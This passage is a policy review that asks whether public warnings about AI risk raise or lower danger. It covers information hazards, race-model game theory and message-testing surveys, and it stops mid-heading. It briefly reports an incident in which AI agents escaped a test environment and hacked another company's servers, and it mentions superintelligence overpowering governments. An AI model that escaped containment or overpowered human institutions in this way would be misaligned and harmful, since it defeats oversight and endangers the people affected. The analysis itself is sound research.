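# Do public warnings about AI risk reduce or increase the danger?

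## How a public warning about AI could reduce or increase danger

Public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) tell a general audience that advanced AI systems could cause very great harm, up to human extinction. Scientists, company heads and campaign groups have issued them for more than a decade in books, open letters, advertisements and videos. Many concern superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in almost every intellectual task. Awareness campaigns are organised efforts to make the general public, not only specialists or officials, notice such risks and care about them. Campaigners hope that public concern will lead to safety rules.

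Critics, several of whom share the campaigners' fears, suspect that the same warnings may hasten the danger. Suppose a television programme explains that AI may soon outthink every human expert and that nobody knows how to control it. One viewer writes to a member of parliament to ask for limits. Another, who works in a rival state's defence ministry or manages an investment fund, remembers only the first claim. *AGI and Mainstream Culture*, a forum post from 2017, argued that anyone who wants to avoid an arms race over artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) should try to keep the subject out of the mainstream.

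### From a warning to a rule

In the hopeful account, a warning reaches people and convinces them that the risk is real. The issue then gains salience, which is how important people think it is compared with other issues, whatever their opinion on it. Politicians feel pressure, a legislature or regulator makes a rule, and developers change what they do. If any step fails, the later ones don't follow.

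Public belief that AI is dangerous looks fairly firm. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, wrote in December 2026 that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast. People who disagree are hard to persuade. *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, cites research by Broockman and Kalla on ten-minute doorstep conversations, which are among the most effective persuasion methods known. The conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations.

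The weak point has been salience, or how much AI matters to people compared with other issues. In polls collected in the CeSIA essay, the share of people telling the pollster YouGov that AI would harm society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Yet AI did not appear in the Pew Research Center's February 2025 ranking of 24 national problems, and only about 1% of people named it when Gallup asked an open question about the most important problem. People can worry about AI and still vote based on other issues, such as prices. These polls are well over a year old, and the essay describes AI's salience as low but climbing fast.

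*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which draws on survey data from five countries, proposes turning public attention into pressure by talking about everyday harms such as lost jobs. The theory is that mobilising people around these harms creates "policy demand" for structural measures. Concern can also split along party lines, and then pressure from one side meets resistance from the other. The forum post *AI scares and changing public beliefs* cites the climate debate, where half of the public became much more sceptical while the evidence and expert opinion converged.

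Even strong public pressure may produce a useless rule. Anton Leicht points out in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that the policies that would reduce AI risk change as the technology does. If campaigners had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, its central demand would have been unworkable two years later. Pressure may also lead companies to stop releasing their strongest models and use them only in-house. Campaigners may see this as a victory, but Leicht thinks it can be counterproductive.

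### From a warning to a race

A public warning could increase danger by convincing someone that AI will be very powerful, or that whoever leads in it will dominate everyone else. That person might then invest in AI or start a state programme. Competitors might speed up or cut back on safety because they fear that a rival will get there first, a pattern known as race dynamics. That would leave less time for safety work before dangerous systems exist.

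*Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Cold Takes, January 2023) gives the clearest explanation of how a warning about AI could encourage a race to build it. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it while co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagines someone trying to persuade a friend that building AI hastily is dangerous. The friend won't care about haste without first accepting that AI could be powerful, so the speaker starts there. That idea is also easier to grasp, so it sinks in first, and the friend sets out to make sure the right people build AI before the wrong ones do. Karnofsky calls this the "competition" frame, as opposed to the "caution" frame, in which everyone can lose together. He says he has seen this happen in several significant cases but declines to give examples, so readers have to take his word for it.

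This chain can also break, because a listener who takes in the whole warning, including that AI could harm the people who build it, has much less reason to want to build it first. Believing in AI's power also doesn't settle what a state should do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is in no actor's interest, even the likely winner's. Racing might make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but the paper finds such certainty implausible and adds that deterrence and cooperation can affect what the opponent does. However, it also observes that influential political actors have increasingly concluded that they should race, so the flaws in the case for racing do little to prevent it in practice.

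Hardware may limit how many new competitors a warning can draw into the AI race. 80,000 Hours notes that pursuing superintelligence takes know-how that only a few thousand people have and tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines from a handful of factories. Most governments newly convinced of AI's importance could not reach the front of the race for some time, though they could invest in companies already there. Whether more competition reduces safety depends on further conditions, which formal race models try to specify.

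### Information hazards

The worry that a warning could increase danger draws on the concept of an information hazard, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition covers only true information, so an exaggerated claim about AI may do damage without being an information hazard. Information can meet the definition even if it does more good than harm. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* stresses that a hazard is a risk of harm, not a guarantee of it, and that even spoiling the end of a film counts as one.

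Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which information can carry such a risk. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a sports team planning a surprise party for its coach, and that example can illustrate the three relevant here. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as a note on the coach's desk giving the restaurant and the hour. An idea hazard needs no details. If a player remarks that some teams throw parties for their coaches, the coach, who knows when the birthday is, can work out the rest. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. The booking may have gone unnoticed for weeks among hundreds of entries in the club's shared calendar until somebody suggests looking at Friday.

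Awareness campaigns rarely involve data hazards, since a video for the general public contains no training code, but they can involve idea and attention hazards. Bostrom argues that further discussion of an idea already in the public domain can add risk by making the idea more salient, which is what an awareness campaign is meant to do. Campaigners want to reach voters, but a broadcast also reaches people who can build AI or pay for it, and the hazard lies in making the idea more salient to them.

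Keeping quiet can also be dangerous. Bostrom thinks clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who discovers them may infer that the idea is valuable.

### Risk, capability and stakes messages

How dangerous a warning is depends on its content. A risk message warns that AI could do harm, a capability message is about what AI can do, and a stakes message is about what whoever leads in AI would gain. A reply to the 2017 post, also under *AGI and Mainstream Culture*, relied on this distinction. It argued that campaigners mostly spread awareness of the risk, not the capability, and that nobody had shown that awareness among top politicians would lead to an arms race rather than cooperation.

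The second half of that reply is still an open challenge. The first half is hard to defend, because a listener who thinks of AI as a toy has no reason to fear it. Karnofsky writes in Cold Takes that "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important".

Real campaign texts mix all three. 80,000 Hours suggests telling an elected representative that the length of task AI models can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months (capability) and that techniques for controlling them barely work (risk). It also suggests mentioning that more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked into another company's servers. A worried parent would hear that as a risk message, but a general may hear it as a demonstration of capability. The same text lists a threat to race and win among the ways to persuade China, which makes sense only if winning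 is worth something.

Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026), works harder to keep readers from taking the warning as a reason to compete. Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues that no human could control superintelligence and that it threatens every country, whoever builds it. But Miotti also warns that it could overpower governments and their national security institutions, which a hawkish reader may take as a description of a weapon, and reassures readers that AI in general is "vital for defence, science, and economic competitiveness". That reassurance is a stakes message, included because the proposal would otherwise look like a ban on a useful industry.

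Karnofsky's remedy is to explain how and why AI could turn against its makers, in enough detail that the listener could defend the view in an argument. This gives nobody a reason to hurry to build AI, but it takes far longer than a slogan, so it reaches fewer people.

### The case for telling everyone

According to 80,000 Hours, polls show that most people already think AI is moving too fast, but the issue still needs to become "extremely important" to them, and their governments need to know that it is. Politicians fear public opinion, especially blame for a disaster they were warned about. It argues that if AI risk became one of the country's top three priorities, the US government could stop a race to superintelligence without much difficulty, because the necessary people, chips and buildings are few and easy to find. A treaty with China would then be much easier to reach if China also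 came to see the race as too dangerous. Ordinary citizens are needed because there are too few experts to show what the public thinks. In surveys of US congressional staff, over 90% have said that a visit or personalised email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member.

The plan requires AI to become a higher priority than nearly every other national issue. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this has not happened and expects future AI incidents to help bring it about.

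*The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (February 2026), by the originator of ControlAI's lobbying plan, says that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence or extinction risk, and that persuading them is the easiest step once they have. ControlAI therefore buys advertisements for the public and briefs politicians in person. In little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, of whom 112 backed its campaign for binding regulation. The House of Lords held two debates on the subject in January 2026.

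Some commenters under the post were skeptical. One counted 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112, and found that an unrelated motion critical of AI had drawn 33 signatures. Another distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops people from making a lot of money, and doubted that attention and information would be enough to bring about the real kind. The numbers do refute the advice ControlAI says it had received, that politicians could not bear to hear about extinction, but they are little evidence of whether politicians would pass such laws.

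### The case for restraint

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports that for years people in AI safety avoided public and political attention because they feared sparking an AI race. It adds that this fear had some basis, since Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* gives a theoretical reason for such reticence. When each member of a group can release something on their own judgement, the most optimistic member determines whether it comes out, even if all the others would hold it back. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone will release it in error, so each member should give weight to what the rest think. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* extends the point to facts that are already public, because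 each new citation makes dangerous details a little easier to find, even though it may seem nearly harmless.

This argument is now much weaker for AI. Staying silent keeps a secret only if others stay silent too, and company heads are themselves warning of extinction. A narrower version survives, that people should keep warning but not mention what the winner would gain.

Leicht objects to mass outreach because it could make public concern about AI less credible. He argues that 99 senators sided against a proposed federal ban on state AI laws in 2025 because they believed opposition to it was genuinely grassroots. Once funders visibly build a movement, its opponents can dismiss all public concern as manufactured. People with angrier, simpler causes may also take over the movement, and its excesses may discredit experts who had no part in it.

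Officials might be a better audience for warnings than the public. *The current bottleneck is political will* recommends repeated private conversations with the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs will decide policy. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objects that awareness without concrete proposals turns into racing and new AI companies. The paper replies that advocates now have many clear proposals ready. These give an alarmed minister alternatives to building AI, though the minister could still choose to build it. Warning officials also carries a particular risk, because some of them, unlike most voters, could misread the warning and start an AI programme. Karnofsky's greatest worry in Cold Takes was about people in and around government, especially in national security, whose culture he saw as obsessed with staying ahead of other countries.

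### The counterfactual test

A campaign adds danger only if it tells decision-makers something they would not soon have learned anyway. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), a paper on publishing AI research, uses the term "counterfactual possession" for the extent to which attackers and defenders would have obtained the same knowledge without publication. The same test applies to benefits, so a campaign deserves no credit for a law that would have passed at the same time without it.

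*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that the danger of spreading information depends on who might misuse it. If the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, spreading an easily discovered fact does little harm, because they already know it or will find it. If they are many and unskilled, even an easy insight can be dangerous, because many of them would not have reached it alone. The likely misusers of frontier AI seem to be few and sophisticated. Anyone able to spend tens of billions of dollars on computers can also hire people who read the technical literature, and AI companies advertise what their products can do.

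However, some people in an institution can know about something without its leaders being convinced of it. *The current bottleneck is political will* reports that 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, and that fewer than 1% of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI framed the risk in existential terms. These figures are the best argument for outreach, but they also weaken its usual defence, since it is hard to argue that decision-makers are unaware while also claiming that alerting them carries no hazard because they already know.

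China is the most important case. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. If its leaders have not yet considered what they could gain from superintelligence, a loud American argument about who will win could have a large effect. If they have considered it and decided not to race, or are racing in secret, one more Western video changes very little. China's public behaviour is consistent with all three possibilities.

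A public warning will often change when things happen. Suppose a campaign brings a ministry to a view it would have reached eighteen months later by watching AI products improve. The campaign then makes racing start eighteen months earlier and, if voters would also have changed their minds on their own, brings rules eighteen months sooner. Karnofsky guessed that a world without any awareness-raising might have more time before dangerous AI arrives but almost nobody preparing for it, and that this would be worse. The forum post *Quotes*, which collects remarks on backfire risks in AI safety, expresses doubt that anyone can weigh such effects precisely enough to call an intervention good or bad without making an arbitrary choice. That may be right about the total effect, but individual causal links are easier to study.

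### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal race models show which assumptions lead better-informed competitors to take more risk, but not whether real governments fit those assumptions. Experiments that randomly assign messages can show that a warning changed someone's opinion, but most participants are ordinary citizens, so the results apply far more to voters than to ministers or investors. Statistics on published software flaws record how large numbers of real attackers and defenders acted after a disclosure, but the disclosure in those cases is a data hazard, and the defender can usually install a fix.

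Case histories from biology and nuclear weapons can show how an idea moved from a public statement into a secret programme. Historians tend to pick cases in which something happened, so these histories are better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does. Founders of AI companies can describe what motivated them, though memory and self-interest may distort their accounts. The policy record shows the order in which warnings, spending and rules appeared, but not whether one caused another. During the public alarm of September 2026, much of that sequence took place within a few weeks, as a resignation, a hacking incident and several campaigns put pressure on the same governments.

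## Race models: when shared knowledge makes competitors cut safety

Economists and philosophers study AI races with small mathematical games in which competitors choose how much safety to give up for speed. The best-known result, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is that teams can end up taking greater risks when they know more about each other's abilities, or even about their own. Later models qualify that result a good deal. Some also include how bad competitors think a disaster would be, which is what a public warning is most likely to change.

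### Two teams and a gap

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance equals its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the best performance wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore runs a 30% risk of disaster, and the losers' precautions don't change that risk.

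Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 minus its enmity, which is how much it loses when a rival wins instead. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with enmity 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by some gap. The second team can close the gap by taking fewer precautions. Call the leader's safety level s. If the second team accepts defeat, it gets s × (1 − enmity), because the leader's AI is safe with probability s. To win, it must choose a safety level just below s − gap, which is then also its expected payoff. The two options are equally good when

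s − gap = s × (1 − enmity), or s = gap ÷ enmity.

The leader sets its level of caution at the gap divided by enmity, or at 1 if the gap is larger than enmity, which is the formula in the paper. If the leader were more careful, the second team would gain by undercutting it, and if it were less careful, it would add risk without any benefit.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With enmity of 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. In the second case, the trailing team has an expected value of 0.2 whether it accepts defeat or undercuts the leader. If it accepts defeat, it gets half of 0.4, and if it undercuts the leader, its own safety level drops to 0.2.

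Armstrong and colleagues then compare three states of knowledge. Either nobody knows any team's capability, or each team knows only its own, or everything is public. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and a maximum. A high maximum means that skill mostly decides the race, and a low one means that cutting corners does. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All public |
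|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. It poorly describes companies that now test their models against each other's on public benchmarks.

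The other two columns differ because the danger has different sources. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. When both teams' capabilities are public, the danger comes from the teams being close in capability, even if both are strong. If skill matters a lot, close pairs are more common than weak pairs, so publicity is more dangerous. In the last row, where enmity is moderate and skill matters little, publicity is safer than private knowledge. The paper's formulas therefore don't support the unqualified claim in its abstract that information increases the risk.

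The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster under full publicity from 42% to 67%. A warning that inspired somebody to found another AI company would matter mainly because it added a team to the race.

### When the better team can still lose

The team with the best performance always wins in that model, so even a tiny lead is worth a large sacrifice of safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states compete for a powerful and dangerous military technology, with capability, safety and enmity working as before. The probability that a state wins depends on its lead in performance and on decisiveness, written m, which sets how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning:

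chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead)).

A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness, m, is 1, 73% when it is 5 and 88% when it is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues. Low decisiveness fits a field where researchers are still searching for something that works, while high decisiveness fits a new version of a technology people already know how to build.

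More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises the chance of winning more. Decisiveness also determines whether publicity helps. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In a simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues with enmity of 0.9, the second effect is stronger when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, which makes public knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge. Below that level, private knowledge is more dangerous. At the crossover, a competitor with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time, so publicity can do harm even when the outcome is far from certain.

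When a lead in capability becomes less decisive and luck matters more, rivals who know they are close quickly restore their precautions. They had sacrificed safety only because a small lead would decide the race. A state that knows only its own capability expects, on average, a wider gap, so its chance of winning changes little at first and it restores its precautions more slowly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example through a dangerous test before anyone has won. This makes every version of the race riskier. A state takes fewer precautions because they now partly protect its rival's winnings. The loser also tends to be weaker and more reckless. Assuming that the loser can cause a disaster seems to fit AI better than the original assumption, since a company in second place also trains and tests powerful systems.

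Both models fix the number of competitors in advance, so neither can show whether a warning would bring in new ones, which is much of what critics of awareness campaigns fear.

### What a warning would change

Laboratories rarely learn from public warnings how far they are behind a competitor. The results about information therefore apply to a campaign only when it compares competitors' progress, for instance by claiming that China is just months behind the United States. If such a claim reduced the gap both sides believe in from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance of disaster in the worked example would rise from 80% to 90% at enmity 1.

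Most warnings are about how bad a disaster would be, and in the same model such warnings can reduce the danger. Enmity measures how bad a competitor considers a rival's safe win, from 0 (as good as its own win) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Suppose two governments each think a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, so enmity is 1. They then learn that the disaster could be human extinction, which they place twice as far below their own victory. The rival's victory is now halfway between extinction and their own victory, so enmity falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster in the example falls from 80% to 60%. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for their own model, in which expected safety does not fall as the average harm from a disaster rises, whatever the states know about each other.

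A message about the stakes has the opposite effect. Suppose enmity starts at 0.5 and both governments come to value their own victory twice as highly, but their views of a rival's victory and of disaster don't change. Enmity rises to 0.75, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 73%. A message that everyone would share the benefits of a safe AI, whoever built it, would lower enmity and make both sides more careful.

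Raising the perceived probability of disaster may achieve less than raising its perceived severity. Suppose both teams come to believe that half of all powerful AIs will go wrong for reasons that no precaution can prevent. This halves the value to the second team of both undercutting the leader on safety and accepting defeat, so its preference between them doesn't change and the leader chooses the same safety level. Somebody always builds the AI in these models, so this belief cannot make either team stop.

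Claims about speed may be more hazardous than claims about danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states expecting fast, certain progress probably also believe the race is decisive, so they warn that unfounded hype could increase risk. A campaigner may say that superintelligence is certain to arrive within two years to create urgency for regulation, but a defence ministry that believes the claim has more reason to think a small lead will settle the race.

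### Games in which competitors can hold back

More recent models give competitors a choice between racing and restraint. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, let two countries develop AGI at a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that stays at the baseline pace while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays when

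(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and x is 0.25, so the left side is 2. If both governments put the cost of the danger at 1, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual caution. If a warning convinces both that the cost is 3, mutual caution becomes stable, because neither would gain by breaking it. If they then hear that coming first is worth 18, the left side rises to 4 and the dilemma returns.

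Mutual acceleration is also stable, however great the harm. A country whose rival is accelerating will face that harm anyway, so it may as well improve its own chance of coming first. Convincing only one country therefore achieves nothing in this game, because the unconvinced country accelerates and the convinced one's best reply is to do the same. Abraham and colleagues assume that both sides see the risks the same way, and conclude that cooperation also needs common knowledge of those risks and some way to verify what the other side is doing. A campaign aimed at voters in one country provides neither directly, though it could push a government to negotiate for both. Katzke and Futerman (2024) also see trust as the main obstacle. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it would be so dangerous that states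 wanting to survive should prefer to cooperate.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for how much governments would have to fear catastrophe to pause rather than race. In its model, two states each choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing, which carries none. When the states are equally capable, the race is fairly predictable and the winner takes everything, racing is the only stable outcome if they think catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, and the result depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

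Those thresholds do not look very high for a government that takes extinction seriously. They fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, and to about 0.8 and 2.2 if the outcome of the race is twice as uncertain. Hype that presents progress as certain and talk of total victory would therefore both work against a campaign for a pause.

However, "pausing" is unusually attractive in this model. A state that pauses can still win the race, and if it wins, its superintelligence is perfectly safe. That is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban, under which nobody could win while it lasted. Roussel and colleagues also assume that the harm from a catastrophe is known, and leave differing beliefs to future work. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025.

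Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Two developers each decide whether to deploy AGI. Suppose deploying costs 1 and the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is safe, whoever deployed it gets its whole value. If it isn't, both developers suffer the same catastrophe. A developer who expects the rival to deploy faces the same 50% chance of catastrophe either way. That developer is therefore better off deploying if the AGI is worth more than 2, whether the harm from catastrophe is 10 or 100.

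For developers to end up better off than if nobody deployed, the AGI would have to be worth more than 12 if the catastrophe causes a loss of 10, or more than 102 if the loss is 100. When the AGI's value is below this threshold but above the one for deploying, developers deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

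Warnings can even speed up deployment if a developer thinks it is safer than its rival. Suppose it gives its own AGI a 50% chance of being safe and the rival's only 45%. It then believes that deploying first removes five percentage points of risk. If a catastrophe means a loss of 10, that reduction is worth 0.5, and the developer deploys once its AGI is worth 1 rather than waiting until it is worth 2. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, the reduction is worth 5, and the developer would deploy an AGI with no commercial value. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and it would make the people most alarmed by a warning the keenest to build AGI first.

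These models disagree mainly about whether one competitor's restraint prevents anything. In Tan's game, the rival deploys an equally dangerous AGI anyway, so greater fear is useless. The same is true in the RAND game once the other country has accelerated. In the game of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses against an equal rival still wins about 18% of the time, and wins safely, so the overall risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 12%. If catastrophe is bad enough, that reduction is worth the likely loss of the race. A real warning is therefore much less likely to restrain a company or government that believes others would build the same thing just as soon and just as dangerously.

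Campaigns can also change the payoffs. Tan shows that a large enough private liability, paid only by the developer who deploys an unsafe system, still affects that developer's choice and can eliminate the suicide region. An arrangement to share the winner's gains can do the same. A campaign that led to a liability law could therefore slow a race even if fear alone would not.

Models of a single decision also miss that AI companies can adjust to each other month by month. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady pace. The further the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, the greater the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1,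 and safety advances at half the top speed of AI. If the effective rate of disaster during a race is below 0.5, keeping pace with safety is not stable, because either firm would gain by speeding up. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and keeping pace with safety are stable. Above 1, constant racing is no longer stable.

The firms in this model care only about profit. Restraint would be easier if they also cared about human life, or if safety research moved faster. If safety advanced at 90% of AI's top speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found that danger that builds up over time could also create conditions for cooperation between states.

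Openness can help sustain restraint here, which differs from its effect in the older models. Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new systems for a while before deploying them. In the middle range of danger, restraint lasts only if this delay is short enough, because a long one lets a firm that cheats build up a large lead before its rival can respond. In a one-off race, seeing that a rival is close only tempts a firm to cut safety, but firms that keep watching each other can also use what they see to enforce restraint. That is a good reason to want AI companies to disclose what their unreleased systems can do, even though Armstrong and colleagues are right that disclosure can make a close race worse.

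### The unilateralist's curse

Race models take it as given what competitors know, but somebody has to decide whether to release information. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* gives a formula for the danger that the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Suppose N groups could each publish something harmful, and each independently has a probability p of mistaking it for something beneficial. The chance that at least one publishes is

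1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five groups, none of them selfish or unusually careless, each have an independent 20% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. With ten groups, it is 89%.

The obvious remedy is to require more agreement, but this creates the opposite error. Suppose the five groups are also 20% likely to mistake a beneficial disclosure for a harmful one. Three possible rules then work out as follows:

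| Who must approve | Harmful disclosure gets out | Beneficial disclosure stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group | 67% | 0.03% |
| A majority | 6% | 6% |
| All five groups | 0.03% | 67% |

If everyone must agree before a warning is published, one person can block a useful warning, which is as bad as one person being free to publish a harmful one. Bostrom and his co-authors count such vetoes as part of the unilateralist's curse. They suggest that group members share their reasoning, hold a majority vote or, if they can't communicate, imagine how a vote would turn out. A campaigner unsure whether to publicise a new argument about the military value of AI could ask whether most other informed people would do so.

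The 67% figure assumes that the groups make independent mistakes. People who work on AI risk read many of the same papers and talk to each other, so their errors probably overlap. If all five groups always made the same mistake, the chance of publication would be 20%. The calculation also assumes that the disclosure is harmful, which is what people dispute about public warnings.

It is also unclear who should have a vote. The paper considers limiting the vote to those able to act, but notes that including everyone affected might be morally better. For AI risk, everyone affected includes the general public, who could hardly vote on whether to release a warning without first learning what it says.

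The paper concedes that following its principle of conformity would not clearly have made the past better, and the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* centres its objection on this concession. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. The paper suggests that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that dissent may have done good in the past because other pressures kept most people too quiet.

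That second reply matters for AI because people in AI safety, who long avoided public attention, may already have been biased against acting alone. The paper accepts that its principle would make such a bias worse. If they had that bias, asking each of them to defer to the others would have kept useful warnings from the public for even longer.

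## Experiments on how people respond to warnings about AI

Race models assume that a message changes what competitors believe. Researchers have tested warnings mostly on the public, usually by showing people a text, video or talk and asking them questions straight afterwards. These studies don't all measure the same thing. Someone may come to believe that AI could cause extinction but support no particular law, or support a law without signing a petition for it or considering it when voting.

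### Extinction or everyday harms

Campaigners disagree about whether to mention extinction. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three co-authors surveyed 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025 to find out which warnings would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each.

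Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked them slightly higher, in fourth place. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Forcing people to choose separates messages that they might all have rated as important on an ordinary scale. But the resulting scores are only relative, so they don't show whether any message would move people to act. The study had no comparison group that saw no message, and nobody had to sign anything. Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the mental health score considerably, while respondents picked the other two mental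 health messages as best and worst about equally often. Unlucky wording could have lowered the existential risk score in the same way, although the paper found that theme mattered more than style.

The paper gives three psychological reasons why extinction warnings fail. People defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them and clinging to what they already believe. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI speeds up its own development feels unrealistic. Finally, they engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, which is hard to do with an AI takeover.

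All three ideas come from research on other subjects, and the paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. The claim about death also has a counterexample in the paper itself, which lists *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among the films that mobilised the public. The paper explains that nuclear war felt real to viewers because they knew about Hiroshima and many people still remembered the Second World War. That supports the point about personal experience but doesn't explain why fear of death didn't make viewers look away.

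The authors have a professional interest in campaigning. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, one for the campaign agency Blue State, and one for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. Their conclusion that somebody must mobilise the public is also a case for their own work, though they have no obvious reason to prefer jobs to extinction as a theme.

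Jobs may not be the best subject for a political campaign, despite coming first. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Warnings about jobs are also messages about what AI can do. An investor who hears that AI will soon replace most office workers may conclude that whoever sells it will make a fortune. A warning about a child's attachment to a chatbot gives that investor much less reason to build more powerful AI.

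Warnings of catastrophe may be more convincing once something has gone wrong. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to a script about AI risk. The first script cited warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's escaped agents, known as the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

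Engagious calls the effect sizable but gives no figures, and the second script also differed in other ways, such as including an acknowledgment that the danger sounds like science fiction. If the finding is right, it is mixed news for campaigners, because the story that best convinced people of the danger also vividly described what an AI system can do.

### How far beliefs move

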